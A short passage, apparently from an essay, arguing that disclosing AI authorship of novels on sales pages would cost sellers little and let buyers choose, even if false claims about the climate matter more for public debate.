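The distinction makes sense if the purpose is to protect public debate, because a false claim about the climate can do harm that a fictional dragon can't, but it makes less sense if the purpose is to let buyers choose. A line on the sales page disclosing AI use would cost the seller almost nothing and wouldn't restrict what anyone writes. If readers didn't care, AI novels would sell as well as before, and human novelists could no longer say they had lost those sales because buyers weren't told.
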